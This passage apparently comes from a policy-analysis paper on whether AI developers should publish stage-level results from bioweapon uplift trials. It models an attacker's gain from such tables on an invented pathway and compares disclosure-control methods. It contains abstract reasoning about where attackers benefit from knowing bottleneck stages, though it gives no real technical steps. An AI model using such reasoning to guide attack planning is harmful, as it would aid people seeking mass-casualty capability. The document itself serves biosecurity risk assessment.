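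The main finding is that the model gave confirmed "material uplift" in one of the four domains. The researchers call uplift material if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. This result does not include the size of the effect, so a domain that narrowly missed the criteria looks the same as one in which the model made no difference. A domain could also fail to qualify because the study had too few participants there. Readers need the number of plans and the size of the effect to tell these cases apart.

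Gupta and colleagues add that the test took place before release and informed decisions about safeguards, and that its results do not describe the model customers received. A published stage table from such a test could therefore mislead both attackers and analysts about how much help the released model would give.

### Developers' model reports

Outsiders learn about many developers' trials only from the reports released with new models, often called system cards, and specialists disagree about what these reports contain. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic ran extended trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that the notable uplift found in these trials contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments relied on qualitative judgment, without control groups, randomization or statistical thresholds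 set in advance. That is not true of all the companies' work, since OpenAI's 2024 study had randomly assigned control groups. The two teams may have been describing different reports, but a reader who consulted only one team's paper would get the wrong impression.

A developer can report an uplift trial as a single ratio, a verdict or a table of stages. For the invented pathway, the ratio would be 2.16. If the developer had set 3 beforehand as the threshold for concern, the verdict would be that the model did not reach it, and a ratio of 1.1 would have produced the same verdict. Verdicts are useful to developers, whose safety policies depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. But if the ratio rose steadily from one model to the next, outsiders who saw only the verdicts would see no change until the threshold was crossed.

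Verdicts from small trials, such as Anthropic's laboratory study with eight participants, are even less informative. Zhang and colleagues describe samples of eight to ten people as typical of earlier uplift studies. A table of stage results from such a trial would not add much, because with four people in each arm, the success rate at a stage can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and one person having a bad day would lower it by 25 percentage points. Details about the method would help outsiders more than stage rates would.

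The October 2025 comparison of model reports against the STREAM standard by Gupta and colleagues left out uplift studies, so it does not show how often developers give stage results. But it found that no model report met all of the standard's criteria, and it would be surprising if developers documented their trials more fully than benchmark tests, which are easier to describe.

Developers do not always oppose detailed publication. Hong and colleagues thank staff at six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for helping to design and run the Active Site trial. A developer may find it easier to support an independent trial of several companies' models than a stage table for its own newest model, because the trial singles out no company and the models are no longer the latest when the results appear.

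### A contrast from cyber security

Reporting by step is more common in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests agents on a simulated computer network where a full attack takes 32 steps, and reports how many steps the agents complete. No human attackers take part, so the tests have no control arm and produce no uplift ratio. The results measure what an AI system can do alone, which may be more or less than it would add to a person's efforts.

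A count of completed steps can reveal a bottleneck even if the report does not name it. If agents must complete the steps in order and repeatedly stop after the same number, anyone who knows the order can tell which step they fail. But the bottleneck is specific to those agents, and a newer model may overcome it within months. The unaided rates from a trial with people are likely to stay informative for longer, so the institute's practice is a weak precedent for publishing those rates.

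The table below runs roughly from the most detailed reporting to the least.

| Study | Participants | Level at which results appear | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Each of 22 steps, by arm | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without; pooled ratio for a typical task 1.42 |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 employees | Each person's result on each day | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
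| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | Average scores for each of five stages, by arm and group | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Average scores for each of eight benchmarks, by arm | Odds ratio of 4.16 for a correct answer |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts in three groups | Headline verdict for each of four weapon domains | Material uplift in one domain |
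| RAND red teams | 15 teams | Viability of whole plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic laboratory study | 8 people | Verdict on the whole trial | No evidence of uplift |

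## How much an attacker would learn from a table of stages

The case for withholding stage results assumes that an attacker would learn something useful from them. Whether that is true depends on what the attacker already knows. Lewis and colleagues say that information poses a high risk only if it adds significantly to someone's capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". The hazard of a stage table can be defined similarly as an attacker's chance of success with the table minus their chance without it.

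### The gain on the invented pathway

Suppose a group using AI would normally complete the invented pathway 8.64% of the time. It has enough money or outside help to double its success rate at one stage, up to 100%, but must choose the stage in advance.

| Stage that gets the help | Success rate before | Success rate after | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 9.6% |
| B | 80% | 100% | 10.8% |
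| C | 20% | 40% | 17.3% |
| D | 60% | 100% | 14.4% |

A group that chooses at random finishes 13.0% of the time on average, while a group that has seen the stage rates chooses C and finishes 17.3% of the time. The table therefore raises the success rate by 4.3 percentage points for a group that doesn't know which stage is hard, or about 43 more successes per 1,000 attempts. It doesn't help a group that already knew C was the bottleneck.

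Most attackers would fall somewhere between these two. If S(i) is end-to-end success with the help at stage *i*, and q(i) is the probability that the group would choose that stage without the table, then:

Gain = S(best stage) − Σᵢ q(i) × S(i)

A group that chooses C 70% of the time, and otherwise picks another stage at random, gains 1.7 points. A group that is wrongly certain that A is the main obstacle gains 7.7 points, more than the group with no idea.

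The gain also depends on what the attacker can do with the information. If the help raised a stage's success rate by only a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%, the group would finish 9.5% of the time whichever stage it chose, because the rates multiply, so the table would not help it choose. Doubling works best at C only because the success rates at the easier stages reach 100% before they double. At the other extreme, a group that could hire someone certain to succeed at one stage would finish 19.5% of the time if it chose the stage at random and 43.2% if it chose C, a gain of 23.7 points.

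In this example, knowing where AI helps would help an attacker less than knowing which stage is hard. Asking a model about every stage usually takes little effort, so most attackers would do so without seeing a table. If a group with no other help used AI at only one stage for fear of detection, it would finish 4.9% of the time by choosing the stage at random and 6.4% of the time by choosing B, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

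An attacker can also learn from failure. Of the groups that attempt the pathway with AI and fail, 63% fail at stage C. A group that can try again with help at the stage where it failed succeeds about 15.0% of the time, and the table would add only 2.3 percentage points. For such a group, the table's main benefit is avoiding a failed first attempt.

### What counts as already known

Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argue in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* that the usual official view, that sharing information useful to terrorists is dangerous, is incomplete and has led governments to keep too much private. According to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shapiro and Siegel found that the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

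Shevlane and Dafoe propose a similar test for scientific research. They ask whether attackers would discover the information themselves or get it from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether an effective defence exists and how hard it would be to put in place. A supplier that already guards stage C, or has no affordable way to guard it, gains nothing from a table that identifies that stage.

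Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Lewis and colleagues about one part of the baseline. Lewis and colleagues would subtract whatever is already widely available. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the arguments that a publication adds little to the existing literature or that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

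The difference matters if several developers have similar tables. Once one has published, the second can truthfully say that its table adds almost nothing, and the first can say that the second would have published anyway. If both arguments are accepted, attackers get the full 4.3 points and neither developer accepts responsibility. Subtracting what attackers already have seems right for estimating the effect of one more table, but Shevlane and Dafoe's approach seems better for setting a policy for all developers.

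### Forecasts and outcomes

If experts can predict a trial's results well, an attacker could ask one instead of reading the table. The Active Site trial provides a rare test of this because two groups wrote down their expectations. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size using assumed completion rates based on pilot simulations. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

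| Source | Completion of the core tasks without AI | Completion with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, with the biosecurity experts' median forecasts in between. However, the samples were small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science.

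The forecasts for the AI arm were clearly too high. Four finishers out of 77 give a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The evidence is weaker for the control arm. Its interval of about 3% to 14% excludes the planners' 18.8% and the virologists' 30%, but the overall forecast of 12% could have been close to the true rate. The forecasters therefore mainly overestimated how much the models would help.

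An attacker choosing where to spend money needs to know which stage is hardest, and someone could know that while being wrong about the overall rate. If an expert overestimated all the rates in the invented pathway by the same proportion, C would still be the lowest. However, Hong and colleagues report that the laboratory work was generally much harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested, though at least one task was easier than expected. The planners had therefore misjudged the pattern of difficulty as well as its overall level. This suggests that even well-informed readers can learn something new from a stage table, and that an attacker with access to an expert would not necessarily know it already.

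The news was useful to defenders too, but it changed their view of the risk only modestly. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasts also became much more alike, perhaps partly because respondents had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's results.

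None of this measures what attackers know. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, biosecurity experts disagree over whether current caution about hazardous information is excessive or insufficient. One expert thinks people underestimate bad actors, and wants the threats discussed openly without giving away recipes. If that expert is right, more attackers may already know which stage is hard than the forecasts suggest, but more of those who don't know may also be able to use a table.

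### Four limits on what readers can learn

Results from a real trial are less reliable than the invented rates, so everyone learns less from them. This may affect analysts more than attackers, because an analyst often needs to know how large each rate is, while the group in the first example needs to know only which is lowest. The table below gives an invented case for each of four limits. The attacker is again a group that uses AI and can double its success at one stage.

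| Limit | Invented case | Analyst's estimate of success with AI | True rate of success with AI | Attacker who follows the published table | Attacker who chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 4 of 20 people pass C | 3.5% to 18% | 8.64% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| Unrealistic stand-in | The real version of D has a success rate of 10% instead of 60% | 8.64% | 1.44% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Selection | Only a quarter of participants attempt D | 2.16% | 8.64% | 14.4% | 13.0% |
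| Ageing | A new model raises success at C to 80% | 8.64% | 34.6% | 43.2% | 45.6% |

A small trial gives imprecise success rates, but it can usually still identify the hardest stage. Four successes in 20 attempts at C give a 95% interval of about 8% to 42%, using the Wilson method that Hong and colleagues used for each arm's success rates. Even if an analyst knew the other three rates exactly, the estimate of end-to-end success could be anywhere from 3.5% to 18%. But even at 42%, C would still have the lowest rate of the four. If 20 people attempted each stage separately, C would have the lowest observed rate in more than 99% of trials. With only five people at each stage, it would still have the lowest in about 84%. A small trial could easily put two stages of nearly equal difficulty in the wrong order, but that mistake would matter little to the attacker.

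Finding the stage where AI helps most is much harder than finding the hardest stage, because it requires comparing two uncertain rates at every stage. With 20 people in each arm at each stage, C would appear to have a higher uplift ratio than B in about a quarter of trials, even though AI gives no help at C. Small samples are therefore a bigger problem for a developer deciding which requests its model should refuse than for an attacker or supplier trying to identify the hardest stage.

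The Los Alamos researchers value detailed observation above statistical significance. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, suggests that small studies, by showing how novices with AI help react to errors, might also point to a particular kind of request for a model to refuse. Such observations could make a small trial more useful than its stage rates alone would, both to defenders and to attackers.

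**Benign stand-ins.** In the table's second case, D is much harder in reality than in the trial. The analyst overestimates end-to-end success sixfold, but an attacker who follows the table still does as well as possible, because doubling the success rate at C or at D has the same effect. An attacker who could make one stage certain would do worse by trusting the table, finishing 7.2% of the time with help at C instead of 14.4% with help at D. The analyst's overall uplift ratio of 2.16 would still be correct if AI still multiplied success at D by 1.2, even though both completion rates were wrong.

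Real trials differ from attacks in several ways. Hong and colleagues tested separate tasks, and they warn readers not to infer that participants could have completed one continuous project. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans that nobody carried out, and they call this artificiality unavoidable in such research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that incentives can dramatically change how well volunteers perform, and that people in the control arm may use AI after hours or share information with other participants. Secret AI use in the control arm would make the measured uplift ratio too small but might not change the order of the stages, in which case it would again harm the analyst more than the attacker.

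Suppose participants can attempt the stages in any order. Everyone attempts A, B and C, but only a quarter find time for D. Of those who try D, 60% pass, so a table that counts everyone gives D a rate of 15%, below the 20% for C. An analyst who multiplies the published rates underestimates overall success by a factor of four. An attacker who relies on the table puts help at the wrong stage and gains only 1.4 points over a random choice. The task arrangements in Hong and colleagues' trial could produce this kind of selection error.

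Selection can reduce the attacker's gain more than small samples do, because it can systematically reorder the stages. An analyst could try to correct for it using each participant's records, but an attacker would have only the published table. Reporting how many people attempted each stage would completely fix the example above but also restore the attacker's full 4.3 points.

**Ageing.** If a new model raises success at C from 20% to 80%, D becomes the bottleneck. An attacker who relied on the old table would now do slightly worse than one who chose at random. This is the only one of the four cases in which trusting the table hurts the attacker. The old table could also hurt the public, because the analyst would estimate success at 8.64% when the true rate had risen to 34.6%. An analyst could reduce the error by testing the new model, but an attacker who noticed that it was better at C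 could do the same.

During Hong and colleagues' trial, GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the results for the AI arm do not describe any one set of models. The researchers published the results about six months after the trial ended, and warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

Even so, the forecasters expected slow change. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, a stage table might remain useful for years. But these forecasters had already been wrong once about the AI arm, and Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Even an outdated table could help an attacker who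 worked without AI.

### Novices and trained groups

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the information but not to discover it. Gupta and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose participants for their study. For most weapon types, they excluded people with no scientific training, who could not turn a model's guidance into action. They also excluded people with moderate or high skill, who could already plan an attack without it.

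An attacker needs technical skill to understand a model's guidance, but not to learn from a stage table that most people fail at C. Using that knowledge takes money, contacts or time. The next table applies the gain formula to four invented groups that all use AI.

| Attacker | Chance of choosing C without the table | What outside help can do at one stage | Gain from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
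| Novice with few resources | 25% | Raise the success rate by a tenth | 0 points |
| Partly trained group | 40% | Double the success rate | 3.4 points |
| Unskilled group with ample money | 25% | Make success certain | 23.7 points |
| Expert group with ample money | 90% | Make success certain | 3.2 points |

A novice without money knows least about the pathway but gains nothing from the table. The experts would usually choose correctly without it, but they gain about as much as the partly trained group because they would lose much more from a mistake. The most dangerous reader is the unskilled group with money. Such groups may be rare, and knowing what kind of specialist to hire doesn't guarantee finding one, as al-Qaeda discovered.

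These gains are per attempt, so the total hazard also depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. Many partly trained groups gaining 3.4 points each could add up to more than one rich group gaining 23.7. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, who may not need it. Attackers who would gain nothing don't affect this total, but a headline about the trial might prompt some of them to try, which is an attention hazard.

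The rates above also assume that every group performs like the trial's participants, so a table from a trial of novices could mislead a trained group. If one member is a specialist who passes C 90% of the time, the group's lowest rate is at D, and further help at C would be nearly useless. The group would have to adjust the novices' results to its own skills, as an analyst does in a transport analysis. But the group knows what its members can do and may be able to test them on harmless tasks, while the analyst has to guess the skills of unknown attackers. Attackers may therefore find the table easier to apply than analysts do.

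### Measuring the attacker's gain

Researchers might measure what readers learn by recording their expectations before and after they see a trial's results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its survey. But the survey had no control group, because every respondent saw the results, and respondents gave probabilities rather than making the choices an attacker would face.

A better study would describe a pathway to volunteers with different levels of training and ask each to assign a limited amount of help to one stage. A random half would see the stage table before choosing. The researchers would use the rates from an earlier trial to calculate the end-to-end success each choice would produce. The gain from the table would be the difference between the two groups' averages. Nobody would have to attempt the pathway, so the study could be much smaller and cheaper than an uplift trial.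 If volunteers without the table chose at random on the invented pathway, 20 people in each group would be enough to detect the 4.3-point gain easily.

The researchers could repeat the exercise with different amounts of help, or show some volunteers only the unaided rates, to find out which part of the table was most useful. They would still have to assume that attackers reason like volunteers with similar training. A large gain among people with some training would support withholding the table, and a gain near zero in every group would considerably weaken the case for withholding it.

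If the study used a real pathway, it would create new hazards. Half of the volunteers would learn the stage rates and could pass them on. The detailed results would also show which stages people wrongly think are easy, and this could be more useful to an attacker than the original table. Even the average gain would indicate whether the obvious guess about the hardest stage is correct, since a large gain would suggest that it is wrong.

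Researchers could avoid these hazards and publish everything by studying a harmless pathway, such as building and programming a small electronic device. But people may know more about where an electronics project usually fails than about where a weapons project does, so the study might underestimate the attacker's gain. Researchers could check it against a second study of a sensitive pathway with a few vetted volunteers, though they would have to decide whether to publish even the comparison.

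## Whether less detailed results can still support transport analysis

If a coarser version of the stage table were enough for transport analysis, a developer could publish it and withhold the details that help attackers most. Whether it is enough depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the attackers being studied differ from the trial's volunteers only in their training, the analyst needs no stage rates. But if those attackers already have a way past stage C, the analyst needs something very close to the success rate at C.

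### Reweighting by group

Suppose a trial of the invented pathway has two groups. The first group is novices, who finish 4% of the time without AI and 8.64% with it, as before. The second group has broad training that helps at several stages, and its members finish 18% of the time without AI and 32.4% with it.

| Population | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Gain in percentage points |
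|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4% | 8.64% | 2.16 | 4.6 |
| Trained people | 18% | 32.4% | 1.80 | 14.4 |
| The trial, with 80% novices | 6.8% | 13.4% | 1.97 | 6.6 |
| A target population with 20% novices | 15.2% | 27.6% | 1.82 | 12.4 |

The success rates in the last two rows are weighted averages of those in the first two. For the target population without AI, for example, 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 18% = 15.2%. An analyst who had only the trial's totals and assumed the same 6.6-point gain for the target population would underestimate the true gain by almost half. With the completion rates for each group, an analyst could correct the estimate for any mix of novices and trained people.

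Readers can infer little about the stages from the completion rates. The trained group's 18% completion rate could come from unaided stage rates of 90%, 80%, 50% and 50%, or from 100%, 90%, 40% and 50%, or from many other combinations. A developer that publishes only its trial's totals therefore can't justify withholding each group's completion rate by arguing that stage rates are hazardous.

Narrow groups are an exception. Suppose the trained people had experience relevant only to stage C. Their overall unaided success rate is 4.5 times the novices', so if the experience doesn't help at any other stage, their rate at C must also be 4.5 times the novices'. No rate can exceed 100%, so a reader could work out that at most 22% of novices pass C. Broad traits are safer to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that several practitioners found it helpful to collect participants' education, background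 in chemistry or biology, and experience with AI, most of which would not point to a single stage.

Completion rates by group are also imprecise when few people finish. If each arm had 75 people, 15 of them trained, about three of the trained people in the arm without AI would finish. The 95% confidence interval for their completion rate would be about 7% to 45%, and an estimate for the target population would depend mostly on those 15 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a P value below 0.005 before researchers make a new claim about AI's effect, and few uplift trials could meet that standard for a subgroup. A team that expects outsiders to reweight its results could recruit extra trained people.

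### When the answer is the stage rate

For a novice who already has a way past C, the true success rates are 20% without AI and 43.2% with it, as calculated earlier. The first figure is the product of the rates at A, B and D. The rate for the whole pathway is that product multiplied by the rate at C, so anyone who knows both can find C by division:

4% / 20% = 20%

The figures with AI give the same result, because 8.64% / 43.2% is also 20%. Anyone who knows the published total can therefore calculate the rate at C from an exact answer to the analyst's question, however the developer presents it. An approximate answer still lets them estimate the rate. If the analyst learns that unaided success is between 10% and 40%, readers can infer the same range for C.

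A coarser format can still be worthwhile if it gives the analyst a usable estimate without revealing to the attacker which stage is hardest. This section compares five formats using the novices' results. The attacker is again a group that uses AI and can double its success rate at one stage. It finishes 13.0% of the time if it chooses the stage at random and 17.3% if it knows to choose stage C.

Merging A with B and C with D gives, as before, pass rates of 40% and 10% without AI, and 72% and 12% with it. The 10% for C and D could mean that only 10% pass C and all of them pass D, or that everyone passes C and only 10% pass D. The analyst can therefore conclude only that someone who already has a way past C would succeed between 4% and 40% of the time without AI, and between 8.64% and 72% with it. These ranges include the true rates of 20% and 43.2%, but are too wide for most purposes.

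The analyst can narrow the range by assuming that AI doesn't reduce success at any stage. AI multiplies success at A and B together by 1.8 and at C and D together by 1.2, so D's own ratio must be between 1 and 1.2. Multiplying this by 1.8 gives an uplift ratio between 1.8 and 2.16 for someone who no longer needs to complete C. That range is fairly precise, but the gain in success rate could still be anywhere from 3.8 to 38.7 percentage points, so the analyst could not say how many extra attackers would succeed.

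The attacker loses less than the analyst. It can still see that the second half of the pathway is harder, and if it chooses between C and D at random, it finishes 15.8% of the time. Merging reduces its gain from 4.3 points to 2.8. A group that could make one stage certain loses more, because choosing D instead of C lowers its chance of finishing by more. Its gain falls from 23.7 points to 9.3.

The developer could instead report each rate as a range (0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%), with a rate on a boundary going in the higher range. The analyst could then work out that someone past C has a 19% to 56% chance of success without AI, and a 35% to 75% chance with it. The 35% limit comes from dividing the public total of 8.64% by 25%, because C's rate with AI is below 25%. The range with AI is much narrower than the one from merged stages. The range without AI is about as wide as before, but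 its upper end is three times its lower end instead of ten times. However, C is the only stage in the lowest range, so the attacker gets its full 4.3 points.

Wider ranges could hide C among other stages. If the developer said only whether each AI-assisted rate was above 60%, C and D would fall on the same side, and the attacker would learn no more than from merged stages. The analyst would do slightly better, with a range of 14.4% to 60% instead of 8.64% to 72%. But the developer would have to choose the 60% cut-off after seeing the results, since a cut-off chosen in advance might leave C by itself.

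Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, formally study this technique, which they call quantization. They consider an organization that wants to share data while hiding one summary figure. For example, a cloud provider might treat its mix of server types as a business secret. They measure privacy by how likely an attacker is to guess the figure to within some tolerance, and distortion by how far the released data differ from the original. In the cases they analyse mathematically, quantization is close to the best possible trade-off between privacy and distortion, usually within a factor of three, provided that the ranges are small compared with the spread of possible values. This result is less encouraging for stage tables, because an attacker who wants to know which stage is hardest needs only the order of the rates, and small ranges are most likely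 to show it.

**Unnamed stages.** A developer could publish exact rates but shuffle the rows and remove the labels. The analyst would then know that getting past one stage raises AI-assisted success to 9.6%, 10.8%, 14.4% or 43.2%, but not which figure belongs to C. This is enough to establish the exact worst case, because no attacker with a way past a single stage would exceed 43.2%. Attackers would have to guess which stage is hard, unless they knew enough about the real pathway to match the rows to the steps. However, a discouraged group would still learn that one obstacle accounts for most failures, which might be reason enough to look for it.

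The developer could publish the two totals and the uplift ratio at each stage (1.125, 1.6, 1.0 and 1.2) but no stage rates. Readers could then reproduce all the earlier calculations about removing AI help. They could also calculate the exact uplift ratio for someone who has got past C, which is 2.16. However, they could only narrow that person's success rate to between 4% and 46% without AI, and between 8.64% and 100% with it.

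The ratios don't show which stage is hardest. A ratio of 1.0 at C could mean that nearly everyone fails there with or without AI, or that nearly everyone passes. In the earlier examples, knowing which stage was hardest helped an attacker more than knowing where AI helped. This format therefore withholds the more hazardous information while keeping most of what a developer needs to place safeguards on a model. Its main weakness is that small trials measure stage ratios unreliably, which could lead developers to put safeguards in the wrong place.

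A typical-stage effect is a single pooled figure, so it reveals the least about individual stages. In the invented pathway it is 1.21, because four equal stage ratios of 1.21 would multiply to the overall ratio of 2.16. An analyst who used it for an attacker who can bypass one stage would cube it and get 1.78, whichever stage was bypassed. The true ratio is 2.16 if the attacker bypasses stage C but only 1.35 if the attacker bypasses stage B.

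The typical effect of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues reported comes from a hierarchical model. The model gives each task its own AI effect but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution, so estimates for tasks with few successes draw on data from the others. It also allows for differences in participants' skill. When the researchers tried other models, the pooled estimates were broadly similar but the estimates for individual tasks differed. A pooled effect may therefore be more trustworthy than the stage effects behind it, and an analyst can use it to guess AI's effect at a stage the trial left out. It is little help in estimating what happens when an attacker skips a particular stage that the trial included.

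### Sending the question to the data

A developer could also keep the records private and answer outside analysts' questions about them. It would first publish the covariates it had recorded. An analyst would specify a target population, such as one with 20% novices, and the developer would reweight its participants to match. In a trial with 80% novices, each novice would get a weight of 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8) and each trained participant a weight of 4 (0.8 / 0.2). The developer would then return the reweighted success rates, 15.2% and 27.6%, or only the uplift ratio of 1.82.

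Reweighting makes estimates less precise. In an arm with 60 novices and 15 trained people, an estimate using these weights is about as precise as one from an unweighted sample of 23. The developer should therefore give the analyst a confidence interval with each answer, or at least this effective sample size.

Drug companies already do something similar. A company often wants to compare its drug with a rival's when no trial has tested them against each other. It has individual records from its own trial but only published averages from the rival's. In a matching-adjusted indirect comparison, the company reweights its own patients until their average characteristics match those in the rival's trial, then compares the results. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 18* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2016) reviews the method and makes recommendations for companies submitting evidence to Britain's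 National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments.

With the medical method, an organization can reweight its records to match a population for which it has only summary figures, but this can go wrong if the organization chooses the population. *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (Fang and He, 2025) discusses an invented example in which two companies use the same data and each finds that its own drug is better. Each has tested its drug against the same older treatment. The effect on survival, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio, is 1.12 in both trials.

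The first drug works best for Black patients, who made up a third of its trial and two thirds of the second drug's trial. When the first company reweights its patients to match the second trial, its drug's effect rises to 1.54, and it claims an advantage of 0.42. The second drug works best for the other patients, who made up a third of its own trial and two thirds of the first. When its maker reweights its patients to match the first trial, it gets an effect of 1.52 and claims an advantage of 0.40. Both companies' arithmetic is correct, but they compare the drugs in different populations. In a population with equal numbers from each group, both drugs have an effect of 1.30, so neither is better.

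Fang and He propose that an arbitrator, such as a body that assesses treatments, should make two companies comparing their treatments use the same population. In one version, the companies send the arbitrator their patients' characteristics but not the outcomes. The arbitrator calculates a weight for each patient and returns the weights, which the companies apply to their own results. An AI safety institute could do this for two developers' uplift trials without seeing either stage table. Without a shared population, each developer could assume the kind of attackers for whom its own model looks safest.

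The comparison with medicine is imperfect because Fang and He's arbitrator keeps the weights stable by choosing the population that the two trials have in common, whereas attackers may not resemble the people in either trial. The institute would have to invent a population of attackers and might get it wrong, although it could run the calculation for several possible populations.

Outsiders would also need some assurance that the developer had run the analysis they asked for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends having an independent party confirm that a study's code runs and produces the reported results, and an attestor could do the same for each answer. Public code would help, since an outsider could, for example, write a reweighting as a change to the code that Hong and colleagues published and ask them to run it on their records. The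 same guidelines suggest stating the population, AI access, comparison and period for any finding, and adding that applying the result more widely needs further evidence. Answers in this form would be harder to quote as if they applied to all attackers.

This arrangement gives the analyst almost as much information about covariate groups as publication would. The analyst could work out the completion rates of novices and trained people from two answers about different mixes of them, but those rates are not very hazardous. Questions about stages are more hazardous. If an analyst asks about attackers who have a way past C and the developer answers 20%, the analyst can calculate the rate at C by the division above. Asking about a mixed population doesn't prevent this. If 30% of novices have a way past C, the answer is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%, and the analyst, who chose the 30%, can work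 backwards to the 20%.

### Subtraction and suppression

National statistics offices have dealt with this kind of leak for decades. They publish tables about people and businesses while trying to keep individual answers confidential. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) covers this practice. The basic problem is that a reader can often work out a withheld number by subtraction. The next table shows what happened to the 10,000 novices who attempted the invented pathway without AI, with one number withheld.

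| Outcome | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Failed at A | 2,000 |
| Failed at B | 4,000 |
| Failed at C | Withheld |
| Failed at D | 400 |
| Finished | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The other outcomes add up to 6,800, so 3,200 people must have failed at C. Since 4,000 people reached C, the success rate there was 20%.

To prevent this, a statistics office would withhold at least one more number, a practice called complementary suppression. If the developer also leaves out the failures at D, the reader knows only that 3,600 people failed at C or D, so the rate at C could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Merging the two stages produces the same uncertainty, so suppression is no better for the analyst, and two blanks beside C and D draw more attention than one combined figure would.

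The developer would have to check every table it published against the others. If it withheld the number of failures at C and D for novices but gave it for trained people and for the trial as a whole, a reader could work out the novices' figures by subtraction. Each extra breakdown by education or experience adds more calculations to check.

Dandekar, in *Statistical Disclosure Control of Sensitive Tabular Data by Complementary Cell Suppression*, explains that agencies typically judge whether they have withheld enough by calculating the lowest and highest values each missing number could have. Dandekar also warns that these bounds are limited in what they can prove. One limit for a stage table is that readers may know things that are not in it. The bounds of 10% and 100% for C assume that the reader knows nothing about D. An attacker who practised a harmless version of D and passed about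 half the time could guess that D's rate was 50% and calculate that C's was 20%.

### Limiting the questions

A developer that answers questions instead of publishing tables has a similar problem, because readers can combine answers. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, warns that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". In a differencing attack, someone compares answers to two questions that differ in a single respect, such as one about the whole pathway and one about the pathway without C. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists one such attack on the Israeli census.

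Limiting how many questions people can ask, the usual defence, wouldn't be enough for a stage table, because the total is already public and a single question about C reveals the rest. The developer would have to refuse any question about getting past a particular stage, and refuse equally for all four stages, since refusing only for C would show where the problem was.

A limit on the number of questions makes more sense if each question covers several stages. Suppose an analyst thinks that 60% of attackers have no outside help and that, for each of the four stages, a different 10% have a way past it. The answers are 6.5% without AI and 13.0% with it, a ratio of 2.0. This may be more useful to a risk modeller than the answer for C alone, because real attackers presumably have different advantages. A careful reader could calculate from the 6.5% and the public total that the hardest stage has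 an unaided rate of roughly 19% to 27%, but could not tell which stage it is, because all four have the same weight in the question.

Anyone who had answers to four questions with different mixes could work out every stage rate. The developer could therefore answer only one or two such questions per trial and publish the answers, so that nobody could collect more by asking under another name. It would also have to consider comparable trials by other developers. A strict limit would mean choosing which outsiders' assumptions to test. An independent body could make that choice with less suspicion of favouritism than the developer.

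Answers to yes-or-no questions reveal even less. An official might ask whether bypassing any single stage would let novices with AI succeed more than half the time. The answer is no, from which readers would learn only that every stage has an AI-assisted success rate above 17%. But about seven such questions with different thresholds would narrow the highest success rate achievable by bypassing one stage to within a percentage point, so the developer would need to limit these questions too.

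### Why differential privacy doesn't solve the problem

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical method for releasing statistics safely, and it may seem suited to uplift trials. It adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data were included. Formally, a procedure K satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible outputs S:

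Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in S]

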